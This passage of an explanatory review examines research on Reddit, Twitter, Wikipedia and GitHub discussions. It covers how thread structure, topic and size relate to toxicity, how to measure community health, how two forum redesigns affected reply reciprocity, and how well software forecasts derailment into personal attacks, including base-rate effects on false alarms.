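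### Is it the topic, or the size?

Political threads could account for much of the link between hostility and thread shape. *Deconstructing the structure of online conversations on Reddit* (Yu and Dhillon, 2022) cites work by González-Bailón and colleagues in which political threads were wider and deeper on average than others. In the paper's own sample of 250,000 Reddit posts, a community's topic helped to explain the structure of its threads. Political posts also attract ruder replies. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average toxicity of the replies to each Reddit post on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.22 in political communities and 0.09 in others. A program that flags deep, wide threads may therefore be picking them out because they are political rather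 than because they are hostile.

Avalle and colleagues found the link between length and toxicity within separate collections on science, vaccines, climate change and news, so broad subject areas can't fully explain it. But one label can cover very different subjects. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) found that posts on the social network Truth Social were less toxic on average than posts on Reddit, but more toxic when the subject was conflict between political parties.

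The paired test on Twitter controls for topic most strictly, and there predictions based on a reply's position in the tree beat guessing by only three percentage points. However, that test compares replies within a thread, so it can't show how much of the difference between whole threads is due to their subjects.

A simpler problem with size is that if one toxic message makes a conversation count as toxic, longer conversations will count as toxic more often even if people behave no differently in them. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021), in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, used this definition on a random sample of 85,389 Twitter conversations, counting only direct replies, and found that toxic conversations were longer. About 11% of the tweets were toxic. If those had been scattered at random, a conversation of two tweets would have had a 21% chance of containing at least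 one (1 − 0.89²), and a conversation of ten tweets a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰).

Looking only at conversations with at least one toxic tweet reverses the bias, because a two-tweet conversation must then be at least 50% toxic, while a ten-tweet conversation can be just 10% toxic.

Saveski and colleagues and Avalle and colleagues avoid this problem by using the share of toxic comments. Some researchers combine counts and shares. In *DeTox-Fed* (2026), which describes a detector for the social network Mastodon, one rule counts a conversation as toxic if its opening post is toxic, or if its toxic replies reach both a minimum number and a minimum share. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) instead follows each branch of a Twitter conversation only until the first toxic reply and estimates the risk of one at each step, so a long branch doesn't count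 as worse just because it has more replies.

Thread size still affects the follow graph when follows are measured as a share of those possible. Ten people have 90 possible follows among them and a thousand people have 999,000, but nobody follows a hundred times as many accounts because a thread is larger, so big threads will almost always have sparse follow graphs. Saveski and colleagues report the link between density and lower toxicity for threads of all sizes together, so thread size may explain some of it. The results for pairs of people are better evidence that social ties matter.

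### Could the classifier be producing the pattern?

Random labelling errors would mostly blur a real pattern, but errors that vary with topic are worse because they could create a false one. If a classifier overestimates the toxicity of comments about abortion, and threads about abortion grow deep, then deep threads will look toxic even when people are polite.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) ran the toxicity classifier Perspective on messages from political discussions, and fewer than 5% were flagged. Most of the flagged messages concerned sensitive topics such as immigration or abortion. People may have been ruder about those topics, or the vocabulary alone may have raised the scores. Classifiers also disagree with one another. Shankaran and Sharma compared Perspective with another model on about 104,000 Reddit comments and found only moderate agreement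 (a kappa of 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

Still, classifier error probably doesn't fully explain these patterns. Saveski and colleagues found the same patterns with stricter thresholds. Avalle and colleagues repeated their analysis of thread length on new data with three different classifiers and got similar results. The GitHub labels came from a different method, and deeper chains were again more toxic, though the effect of length nearly vanished. The link with depth therefore holds when toxicity is measured differently, but nobody has yet shown how much of it remains once topic and size are also held constant.

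### Controversy and hostility

People disagree in a controversial thread, while in a hostile thread they attack each other. Moderators usually want to stop only the hostility, but the two kinds of thread can look very similar in a diagram.

*A Motif-based Approach for Identifying Controversy* (Coletto, Garimella and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that detects disagreement in Twitter threads. It uses seven patterns that can occur between two people, each a combination of who follows whom and who has replied to whom. With only standard measures of size, depth and speed, the program classified 76–78% of threads correctly. Adding the two-person patterns and some three-person ones raised this to 83–85%.

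The controversial threads were deeper than the others but no larger, replies came faster, and people more often answered someone they didn't follow. Saveski and colleagues also found depth and replies from strangers in toxic threads, so a moderation tool that relied on those signs would flag an argument whether or not anyone was rude.

The accuracy figures need some caution because Coletto and colleagues gave every thread the label of its Twitter page. They chose 11 pages whose posts were almost all controversial and 7 whose posts almost never were. A program could do well by recognising the habits of a page's audience, and the paper has no test on pages outside the training data.

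Avalle and colleagues measured controversy by the spread of political leanings among commenters, which they inferred from the news outlets the commenters had "liked" or otherwise endorsed. They could do this for four datasets, from Facebook, Twitter and Gab, a site with little moderation. In all four, controversy and toxicity rose with thread size. This fits the idea that disagreement makes threads longer and ruder, but it doesn't show that a given argument will turn nasty.

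Seckin and colleagues separated controversy from toxicity more directly. They trained one model to estimate from a post's text how likely people are to argue about it, and another to estimate how toxic the replies will be. The two estimates were related but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.48 across Reddit posts. Posts about abortion and the January 6 riot at the US Capitol tended to score high on both. Posts about student loan forgiveness, health insurance and climate change were often controversial without attracting many toxic replies.

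*Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) treats the combination of width and depth, both supposed warning signs of hostility, as evidence of deliberation, on the reasoning that a wide thread contains many opinions and a deep one examines them at length. Most of the Reddit sports communities it covers did well by that measure. A site that down-ranked wide, deep threads to reduce hostility would also down-rank these discussions.

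Posts on the same subject can differ in predicted reply toxicity depending on their wording. Two of the posts that Seckin and colleagues compare are about gun control, and both are in the top 2% for controversy. One asks how gun laws could satisfy both parties, and its predicted reply toxicity is at the 30th percentile. The other calls opponents of gun control "scum" and is at the 95th.

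## Is back-and-forth conversation a sign of a healthy community?

Saveski and colleagues found that Twitter threads with more back-and-forth were often less toxic than others of similar size. But low toxicity alone doesn't make a community healthy. Some researchers have instead asked members how they feel about their community, or had people judge how helpful its conversations are. Two websites also changed how they displayed replies, which created something close to an experiment.

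### How members feel about their communities

Weld and colleagues, who counted the eight reply and voting motifs described earlier, surveyed 2,826 Reddit users about 281 communities and compared the answers with 30 days of activity on the site. They wanted to explain people's "sense of virtual community", which is roughly the feeling of belonging to an online group and mattering to its members. Respondents rated a series of statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, produced three dimensions:

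- Membership and belonging: people feel at home in the community and expect to stay.
- Cooperation and shared values: members help one another and want similar things.
- Connection and influence: people know other members, have friends there and feel they can affect what the community is like.

Communities scored 0.50 on average for cooperation, 0.35 for belonging and −0.81 for connection. Reddit users evidently expect help from people they don't know, so a community can score well on cooperation and belonging without many personal ties.

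Weld and colleagues then tried to predict the scores from controls, structure and language style. The controls included how active each respondent was and how old and busy the community was. Structure meant the motifs, and language style meant counts of certain kinds of words, such as thanks, pronouns and internet slang. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that each model explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

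| Information in the model | Connection | Cooperation | Belonging | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.152 | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Controls and structure | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.113 | 0.160 |
| Controls and style | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.303 |
| Controls, structure and style | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.305 | 0.331 |

Adding structure raised the overall figure by 0.060 when the model had only the controls, but by just 0.028 when it already had language style. The word counts used to measure language style therefore captured much of what structure could explain. These were simple dictionary counts, so a language model might capture even more.

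Conversation structure helped most in explaining cooperation, doubling the variation explained by the controls alone. Cooperation scores were higher in communities where posters more often answered the people who replied to them (a coefficient of 0.182, significant at the 5% level). The coefficient for belonging was 0.090, which was not statistically significant, although Weld and colleagues include it among their findings. For connection, only the version of this pattern that begins with a comment stayed in the model, also with a positive coefficient. Belonging was higher where commenters more often upvoted the replies they received. Downvoting was not significantly associated with cooperation, belonging or connection.

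Weld and colleagues put all the community features on the same scale, so the features' coefficients can be compared. For cooperation, the coefficient for the reply pattern (0.182) is close to the one for internet slang and emoji (0.156). The evidence for encouraging replies is of the same kind as the evidence for encouraging emoji, and few people would conclude from the latter that moderators should encourage emoji.

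The survey captured feelings and activity over roughly the same period, so it can't show which came first. People who already feel at home may reply more. A community's topic could also affect both feelings and activity, and the models didn't control for it. Health communities, for example, scored above average on all three dimensions, and someone who asks about a symptom has a reason to answer follow-up questions.

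The sample is also limited to English, leaves out small communities and averages about ten respondents per community. It misses people who had already left in frustration. Four of the six authors list Reddit as an affiliation, and Reddit ran the survey. Reddit's involvement gave the researchers voting data that outsiders can't get, but the company has a commercial interest in keeping people talking.

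A strong sense of community isn't always good for outsiders. Survey scores for connection and cooperation were higher in communities whose members more often used words such as "they". One possible reason is that groups bond by talking about outsiders. The survey didn't ask outsiders for their opinion.

### Predicting a good conversation from its first comment

In *Conversations Gone Alright*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) judged individual conversations instead of whole communities. They collected about 26 million Reddit conversations from 2017 and tried to predict which would turn out well. Each conversation consisted of one direct comment on a post and all the replies below it.

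Bao and colleagues defined a good outcome with 22 measures in eight categories: sharing information, gratitude, raising others' esteem, social support, social cohesion, donating, mentoring and the absence of antisocial behaviour. Some measures came from the text, such as counts of thanks, compliments and replies that a classifier recognised as advice. But the measures of social cohesion included the number of participants, the depth of the reply tree and the longest exchange between two people, so back-and-forth counted as a good outcome by definition.

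To check the definition against human judgement, two annotators compared 2,388 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair with more prosocial behaviour. Their choices correlated with the length of the longest two-person exchange (0.62), the total number of replies (0.60) and the number of thanks (0.32). The correlations with average politeness (0.03) and average supportiveness (0.05) were not significant.

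The annotators' task favoured long conversations, which have more room for advice, jokes and thanks even if their comments are no kinder, so the result is weaker evidence for back-and-forth than it looks. Average politeness and supportiveness, which don't rise just because a conversation is longer, barely correlated with the annotators' choices. The share of non-toxic replies, which length doesn't inflate either, did correlate with them, at 0.34.

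Bao and colleagues then combined the measures into a single score. It correlated with the annotators' choices at 0.63, only slightly better than the number of replies alone. A site that promoted conversations with high scores might mostly promote long ones, including some long arguments.

Their models predicted this score from the post, the first comment and some context. The features included the topics and sentiment of the text, its reading difficulty, the community, the time of day and how soon the comment followed the post. There are no replies at that stage, so the models couldn't use back-and-forth to make predictions. The two best models explained 26% and 27% of the variation in scores. Errors were largest in communities that included r/changemyview and r/PoliticalDiscussion, where people argue at length and a moderator might most want a reliable forecast.

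In a harder test, a model had to pick which of two first comments on the same post would lead to the more prosocial conversation. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people and 50% for guessing. Bao and colleagues call this a 24% improvement on human performance because they compare margins over chance, which were 7.8 percentage points for the model and 6.3 for people. The model's lead over people was 1.5 points, or about five pairs in a test set of roughly 339. A site that used the model to decide which comment to show first would choose the wrong one in about 42 of every 100 such pairs.

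### After a comment breaks the rules

Healthy communities might also be better at getting a conversation back on course after someone misbehaves. In *Conversational Resilience*, Lambert, Rajagopal and Chandrasekharan (2022) examined 239,348 conversations in eight Reddit communities. Each conversation was a single branch of the reply tree, from a direct comment on the post down to the last reply, and included at least one comment that moderators had removed.

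About 53% of the conversations continued after the first removed comment. Of those, 64% contained another removed comment, only 5.5% contained a prosocial comment, and 31% contained neither. Lambert and colleagues counted a comment as prosocial if it included thanks, laughter or a donation link, or if a language model gave it a high score for agreement, politeness or support.

Recovery therefore seems rare, but moderators also remove comments that aren't hostile. The rules of r/science ban jokes and off-topic remarks, and Lambert and colleagues point out that even a comment thanking someone would be removed there. r/science supplied nearly half of the conversations. Excluding it, the published counts imply that 51% of the conversations that continued had another removal and 7.7% had a prosocial comment. In r/nba, a basketball community, the figures were 23% and 15%. The numbers depend heavily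 on how strict the moderators are, which makes it hard to rank communities by their ability to recover.

When the writer of a removed comment had already posted more comments in the conversation, the conversation was more likely to continue and to include something prosocial later, and less likely to have further removals. Lambert and colleagues suggest that these writers had already shown they could contribute within the rules, so one lapse did less damage. In r/books and r/PoliticalDiscussion, however, more prior comments by the writer were associated with more removals, possibly because long exchanges there tend to be arguments.

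Conversations that had already involved more people also had fewer later removals. A discussion among several people may survive one bad comment more easily than an exchange between two, even if the two have been replying to each other regularly.

Lambert and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predicted what would happen next. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen conversation with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

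| Information in the model | Further removal | Later prosocial comment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the removed comment's words | 0.874 | 0.726 |
| The removed comment's words alone | 0.896 | 0.744 |
| Both | 0.911 | 0.762 |

A model using only the words of one comment did slightly better than one using all the other features together. Those features went well beyond structure, and included toxicity scores, the writer's record of past removals and facts about the community. All of these figures may be too high, because several branches can pass through the same removed comment. The random split could put copies of that comment in both the training and test data, allowing a model to recognise a comment from its training data.

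### Two redesigns with opposite results

These studies compare people and conversations that already differed in many ways. A site redesign gives better evidence about causes because mostly the same community uses the site before and after the change.

In January 2015, Menéame replaced its flat list of comments with a threaded view, which places each reply under the comment it answers. Aragón and colleagues analysed 5.4 million comments from 2011 to 2015, fitted one trend line to monthly reciprocity before the change and another after, and measured the gap between the two. Reciprocity jumped by 0.019 after correcting for chance, and by 0.021 when weighted by the number of replies. It had already been rising for years and rose faster afterwards. In a statistical test covering the whole period, January 2015 was the most likely breaking point.

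The change of layout is the most plausible cause, though the jump is small. Part of the jump could also have come from people using Menéame's reply tags more carefully under the new layout, which would have raised measured reciprocity even without any change in how they talked. The study also didn't measure civility, so the extra exchanges could have been friendly or hostile.

Reciprocity fell at The Guardian, a British newspaper, after it introduced threading in late 2012. In *Threading is Sticky*, Budak, Garrett and colleagues (2017) studied 1.25 million comments by about 84,000 people in five sections of the newspaper's website. Most of their analysis compares the 50 days before the change with the 50 days after. Reciprocity corrected for chance dropped by 0.07 from 0.38, and the weighted version dropped by 0.09 from 0.43. Both measures dropped immediately and did not recover during the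 study.

Budak and colleagues found no detectable change in civility, which they measured by the share of comments that moderators deleted, the share containing words in capital letters and the use of swear words. There was little room for improvement, since moderators had been deleting fewer than 3% of comments. The deletion rate also excludes many insults, because the newspaper's rules allowed them.

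Even so, newcomers became more likely to return. Before the change, about 22% of first-time commenters posted again within 30 days. The rate dipped to 20% around the change, when many regular users were complaining angrily about the new layout, and then rose to 24%. The share of comments that replied to another comment had been about 38%, and after the change it grew faster, by about an extra percentage point every four days.

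Budak and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step, to work out why more newcomers came back. Getting a reply explained part of the increase. The fall in reciprocity made the increase smaller, because newcomers were more likely to return if they had commented on articles where people answered each other. Civility played no detectable part. Reciprocity may therefore help to keep people, but retention can rise while reciprocity falls, and a moderator who measured only reciprocity would have judged the redesign a failure.

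The best explanation for the opposite results is the difference in layout. Menéame nested replies at any depth and kept every branch open, so an answer to an answer stayed visible beneath it. The Guardian allowed only one level of replies and hid all but the first few under each comment. Someone who wanted to be read there did better to answer a comment that had no replies yet than to continue an exchange in the hidden part of a thread. But Menéame's design made new comments that weren't replies harder to find.

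Reciprocity is the share of replies that are returned, so it could also fall just because people write more replies. If people have returned 40 of 100 replies and then write 20 more that nobody returns, reciprocity falls from 0.40 to 0.33, even though nobody has stopped answering. Budak and colleagues raise this possibility, but the timing doesn't fit well. Replies at the Guardian increased gradually, while reciprocity dropped at once and then stayed level. Hiding replies is a better explanation for that pattern, since it changed what people saw from the first day.

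Other differences between the sites may have contributed, since Menéame is a community for sharing links and the Guardian is a newspaper. Also, neither study had a comparison group that kept the old layout. For most of the Guardian's sections, the 50 days before the change included the 2012 US presidential election and the 50 days after included Christmas. However, the newspaper changed its environment section about three weeks before the others, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation.

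Reciprocity evidently depends on page design as well as on how people treat one another. Moderators can compare a forum's reciprocity from month to month as long as the layout stays the same. Comparisons between forums with different layouts, or before and after a redesign, are much less reliable.

### Replying, and replying with reasons and respect

Researchers who study deliberation, discussion in which people weigh one another's reasons as equals, distinguish between simple replying and deliberative reciprocity. Simple replying includes any response to another person, even an insult or an off-topic remark. Deliberative reciprocity requires a reply that stays on topic, treats others with respect and gives at least one reason. The helpful and hostile versions of the baking thread have the same reciprocity, but nothing in the hostile version would count as deliberative.

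People can reply to one another without being respectful or constructive. For *The influence of the deliberative quality of user comments*, Naab, Ruess and Küchler (2023) had research assistants read 5,379 comments, 4,145 of them replies, on the Facebook pages of 14 German news outlets. Nearly all the replies (98.3%) engaged with another commenter or with what that person had written, but only 69.3% were respectful, meaning only that they contained no insults, swearing, stereotypes, threats or similar attacks. An argument, fact, source or personal experience appeared in 38.4%, and 24.2% were constructive, meaning that they addressed the subject of the news story, proposed a solution or asked a genuine question.

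Naab and colleagues report these qualities separately, but their percentages imply that at least 8% (69.3 + 38.4 − 100 = 7.7) and at most 38% of the replies were both respectful and reasoned. Counting every reply on these pages as deliberative reciprocity would therefore overstate it by a factor of at least two and a half. The sample came from busy posts and from the comments that Facebook ranked as most relevant, so the proportions could differ in a small hobby forum.

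The number of replies a comment received was also a poor guide to its quality. Comments that gave reasons received more replies, but respectful comments did not receive detectably more or fewer than disrespectful ones. Respect mattered more for the kind of reply a comment received. The odds of a respectful reply were 1.7 times as high under a respectful comment as under a disrespectful one, and the odds of a constructive reply were 3.6 times as high under a constructive comment. Naab and colleagues think people follow the example of the comments above them, although the same person or subject could also attract similar comments.

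Deliberative reciprocity is a demanding standard, and it doesn't suit every community. In a forum for bereaved people, "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking of you all week" contains no argument but may be exactly the reply someone needs. A politics forum might want to count reasoned replies, while a technical forum might count solved problems and a support group might count replies that the original poster found comforting. A program can use structure to find unanswered posts and exchanges in which both people came back. Sorting those exchanges by quality requires analyzing their text, which brings back the costs and language biases that made structure an attractive alternative.

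## Can software warn that a conversation is about to turn hostile?

Software can give some warning, but it raises many false alarms. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models that forecast derailment, the turn of a civil conversation into personal attacks. The best model classified about 71% of conversations correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, but it also flagged about a third of the conversations that stayed civil. All 13 models used only the text of the comments, so their results are the baseline that forecasts from conversation structure have to beat.

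### From an estimate to an alert

After each comment in a conversation, a forecasting model estimates the probability that a personal attack will come later, given what people have written so far. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system raises an alert.

Suppose the threshold is 0.65, and the estimates after the first four comments of an argument on the baking forum are 0.20, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.35. The system raises an alert after the third comment. If someone makes a personal attack in the sixth comment, the alert was right and came three comments before the attack. If the argument ends peacefully, the alert was a false positive, even though the estimate dropped after the fourth comment.

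Under this rule, a civil conversation has to stay below the threshold after every comment to avoid a false alarm. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of setting one off, a civil conversation of six comments would have a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). Real estimates aren't independent, because tension usually lasts for more than one comment, but a longer conversation still gives the system more chances to be wrong. Waiting to raise an alert is also risky, because the system can't predict when the attack will come, and an alert that comes after the attack counts as a miss.

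### Two collections of conversations

Zhang, Chang and colleagues introduced the task of predicting whether a conversation will turn hostile in *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), using the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Altarawneh, Jenkin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a toxicity classifier was used to find conversations in which the last comment scored above 0.6 and every earlier one below 0.4. People then checked whether the last comment was a personal attack. The collection now has 4,188 conversations, including those that stayed civil.

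In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil published CRAFT, the first model to update its forecast after every comment. CRAFT first learned to predict the next reply in a large number of unlabelled conversations, then learned from labelled ones to predict which conversations would end in an attack. The researchers also added a second collection of conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In this collection, a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile. If a moderator overlooked an attack, a correct warning about it is therefore counted as a false positive.

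In both collections, each derailed conversation is paired with a civil one of similar length from the same talk page or under the same Reddit post. A model therefore can't do well just by recognising touchy subjects or long arguments. The pairing also means that exactly half of the conversations derail, a far higher share than on a real forum.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Earlier papers had tested their models in incompatible ways, so Tran and colleagues ran all 13 models under the same conditions. Their main test used an enlarged ChangeMyView collection of 19,578 conversations, with a fifth set aside for testing. The table shows five of the models, from CRAFT to small language models the researchers had trained further for this task.

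| Model | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | Civil conversations wrongly flagged | Average warning, in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

Forecasting has improved since 2019 because newer models raise fewer false alarms. CRAFT forecast more of the attacks than Gemma 2, and earlier, but only because it raised alerts so readily that it flagged more than half of the civil conversations. The gap was smaller on the Wikipedia collection, where Gemma 2 was 69.2% accurate and CRAFT 64.8%. Much stronger language models now exist and may exceed 71%.

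Tran and colleagues also gave two of the models only the latest comment, without the conversation before it. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7%, and the accuracy of DeBERTaV3, an older text model, fell from 68.9% to 67.9%. The models apparently rely mostly on spotting a heated comment and much less on following how the argument developed.

The earlier comments matter more for noticing that an argument has calmed down. Ordinary accuracy doesn't capture this, because it counts an alert as final. Tran and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called recovery, which looks at conversations where the model raised an alert but no longer predicted an attack by the end:

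recovery = (alerts rightly withdrawn − alerts wrongly withdrawn) / all test conversations.

Gemma 2 withdrew false alerts in 8.4% of the conversations and correct alerts in 6.6%, a recovery of +1.8 percentage points. When it was given only the latest comment, its recovery was −4.7 points because it withdrew more correct alerts than false ones. Mistral 7B was about as accurate as Gemma 2 but had a recovery of +2.9 points, so it may be a better choice for a tool that displays a changing forecast.

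CRAFT had the highest recovery, +4.9, but also the most false alarms to withdraw. Since half of the test conversations were civil, the published figures imply that CRAFT withdrew 43% of its false alarms and Gemma 2 withdrew 49%.

The choice of threshold made a large difference. Gemma 2's accuracy was only 67.4% before the researchers tuned its threshold on a separate set of conversations. They suspect the training method is the cause, because it uses each conversation only as it stood just before the final comment. A model trained this way gets little training on tense moments that passed, so it overestimates the danger when one occurs. The best thresholds for the top six models averaged 0.65, above the default of 0.5.

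### Waiting to see if an argument cools down

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) report in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that people who tried a forecasting tool in an earlier study named false alarms as its main shortcoming. To find out whether people do better than software, they had nine student volunteers read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, the volunteers either raised an alert or revealed the next comment.

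In their second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma 2 on the same sample. But they forecast only 55.6% of the attacks, so their accuracy was about 70%, close to the model's. The experiment was small, with 90 judgements in each round, half of them on civil conversations, so 15.6% amounts to seven false alarms.

The volunteers seem to have been better than Gemma 2 at recognising tension that would pass. Gemma 2's estimate of the risk fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alerts but only 24% of the volunteers'. The volunteers weren't simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble, because the estimated risk averaged 0.61 when they raised an alert and 0.72 when the model did.

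Kim and colleagues tried to reproduce this by separating the estimate of risk from the decision to alert. When the estimate rises above the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next replies. The forecasting model then estimates the risk again with each reply added separately to the conversation. If at least eight replies bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. Otherwise it raises the alert.

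In one thread about age gaps in relationships, a commenter rather sharply asked another what their opinion actually was. Gemma 2 alone would have raised an alert, but the new system did not, because nine of the ten invented replies were calm. The person who had asked later explained that the question was sincere, and the thread stayed civil.

The method failed in a thread about religion. Nine of the ten invented replies were again calm, and the next real comment lowered the estimated risk. Then the argument flared up again, and a moderator removed a comment before the system had raised any alert. Looking one reply ahead can't reveal a flare-up that comes later. A calm reply also may not calm the other person. In the Reddit exchanges that *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* covers, one person often behaved well while the other behaved badly.

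The results on the large ChangeMyView collection were as follows.

| System | Civil conversations wrongly flagged | Attacks forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 with invented replies | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 with a higher threshold | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

The invented replies cut false positives by 7.6 percentage points, or about a fifth, but the share of attacks the system forecast also fell by 7.7 points. Raising the threshold alone would have achieved most of this, as the bottom row shows. Even though Kim and colleagues chose that threshold using the test results, which a real forum couldn't do, their method still forecast 1.6 points more of the attacks at the same false-positive rate. It kept a small lead at every setting they tried. It is doubtful that this lead justifies running a second language model at every tense moment.

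On the Wikipedia collection, false positives fell only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and a higher threshold worked better than the invented replies. Kim and colleagues had expected little improvement there because the collection excludes conversations with rude comments before the end, so it contains few arguments that heat up and then cool down.

### Forums with little data

These models learned from thousands of labelled conversations, which few forums have. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) tried to reduce the number needed by using speech acts. A speech act is what someone does by writing a comment, such as agreeing, complaining or criticising. A large language model labels the speech acts in the training conversations, choosing from a list of 50, and the forecasting model learns to predict those labels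 as well as derailment. Criticism may be a warning sign in both a political argument and a bug report, even though the words differ.

Learning speech acts helped most when training data was scarce. With 300 to 2,500 training conversations from ChangeMyView, a model that learned speech acts forecast hostility better than one trained only on the text. With all 11,802 conversations, the text-only model was slightly better.

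Speech acts also helped when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on one site and tested it on another. They scored each model by roughly its average precision over all possible thresholds. Among models trained on ChangeMyView and tested on GitHub, the text-only model scored 43% and the version that relied most on speech acts scored 53%. Guessing would score 23%.

In the opposite direction, from GitHub to ChangeMyView, every model's forecasts were worse than guessing on one measure (macro-F1), because the threshold for predicting hostility that suited GitHub didn't suit ChangeMyView. The models still ranked conversations by risk slightly better than chance. A small forum that uses a model from another community would therefore need some labelled conversations of its own, at least to set the threshold.

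Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, got much higher scores on GitHub without training a model. They prompted a language model to summarise how the people in a thread treated one another, leaving out the technical content. The summary covers what each person seems to want, how they argue, how the tone changes and what causes tension. They then used a second prompt to estimate the probability that the thread would become toxic, based on the summary alone. With Qwen 2.5, an open language model, F1 was 0.90 on a collection of 159 threads that became toxic and 207 that didn't, and 0.80 on an older collection from other researchers.

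This was an easier test than the one on ChangeMyView. The program made one forecast for each toxic thread, just before the first toxic comment, so it never had to decide when to raise an alert. Many of the threads already contained frustration or mockery by then. Imran and colleagues had also excluded 34 threads in which toxicity came without warning. The program forecast 86% of the remaining toxic threads, but if those 34 had been included and it had missed them all, the figure would have been 71%. F1 also fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when the threshold was raised from 0.3 to 0.5.

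Their timings are encouraging for moderators, though. In the threads that did show warning signs, the median gap between the first sign and the first toxic comment was three comments. The gap was more than a day in 36% of these threads, long enough for a volunteer to notice an alert and reply.

### What reply links and votes add

Altarawneh and colleagues tested whether conversation structure improves a text-based forecast. Their program treats a conversation as a network, linking each comment to the one it answers, its own replies and other comments by the same person. BERT produces a numerical summary of each comment's text, and the program then mixes in information from the linked comments twice, so that information can travel two links. The program can process the writers' identities and the votes on each comment in the same way before combining everything into one forecast.

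| Information used | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone (BERT) | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Text and links between comments | 66.4% | 62.9% |
| Text, links and writers' identities | 66.9% | 63.2% |
| Text, links, identities and votes | no votes available | 64.7% |

On ChangeMyView, the links and identities together added 1.2 percentage points, and votes added another 1.5. Votes aren't strictly part of conversation structure, because readers cast them in response to what a comment says. If the vote totals include votes cast after the attack, they also give the model information that a live system wouldn't have.

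A stronger text model might remove even these gains. Tran and colleagues got 66.5% on Wikipedia with BERT alone, almost as much as the 66.9% that Altarawneh and colleagues got with links and identities. In the follow-up *Knowledge-Aware Conversation Derailment Forecasting Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Altarawneh, Jenkin and colleagues (2024) added guesses about what each writer intended and how others would feel, drawn from a store of common-sense knowledge. Identities and votes had raised the earlier program's F1 on ChangeMyView by 1.2 points, from 68.3 to 69.5. With these guesses included, identities and votes raised F1 by only 0.6 points, from 69.3 to 69.9.

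Switching to a newer text model helped far more. In Tran and colleagues' tests on the same, older ChangeMyView collection, Gemma 2 reached 71.9%, about seven points above the network program with all its extra information. The tests weren't identical, so the exact gap is uncertain. None of these studies added reply links to Gemma 2 or to a stronger model, so structure might still help a little.

The two collections also limit how much structure can improve a forecast. The paired conversations are about equally long, and on ChangeMyView each is a single branch of the reply tree, so a model can't use the size or width of the whole thread. Most are also short, averaging five or six comments before the end, and Altarawneh and colleagues say their method needs at least four to find meaningful connections. Saveski and colleagues, whose structural forecasts on Twitter were right about 60% of the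 time, had whole threads and the follow graph. A fair test would give a current language model the text of a whole thread, with and without data on the thread's structure and the follow graph.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

On a real forum, most threads never turn hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 10,000 threads do, and that a detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

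| | Threads that derail | Threads that stay civil | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 140 | 1,960 | 2,100 |
| No alert | 60 | 7,840 | 7,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If 2% of 10,000 threads derailed, only 140 of the detector's 2,100 alerts would be right, or 6.7%. If half derailed, as in the test collections, it would raise 3,500 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so 78% would be right. For half of the alerts to be right at the 2% rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.4% of the civil threads.

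The illustrative detector also avoids false alarms better than Gemma 2 does. With Gemma 2's rates from Kim and colleagues' tests, 4.3% of the alerts would be right, and adding the invented replies would raise this to 5.0%. But the invented replies look more useful here than on the balanced test, because they would prevent about 745 false alarms while causing 15 more missed attacks, or roughly 48 fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

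Software might do somewhat better than this on real forums, because the civil conversations in the ChangeMyView tests come from under the same posts as the hostile ones. A request for a bread recipe should be easier to recognize as civil. But the GitHub results suggest that most alerts would still be wrong. On the older collection, Imran and colleagues' program forecast 85% of the toxic threads and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. Rahman and colleagues found that 0.76% of GitHub discussions were toxic, and at that rate about 8% of the program's alerts would be right.

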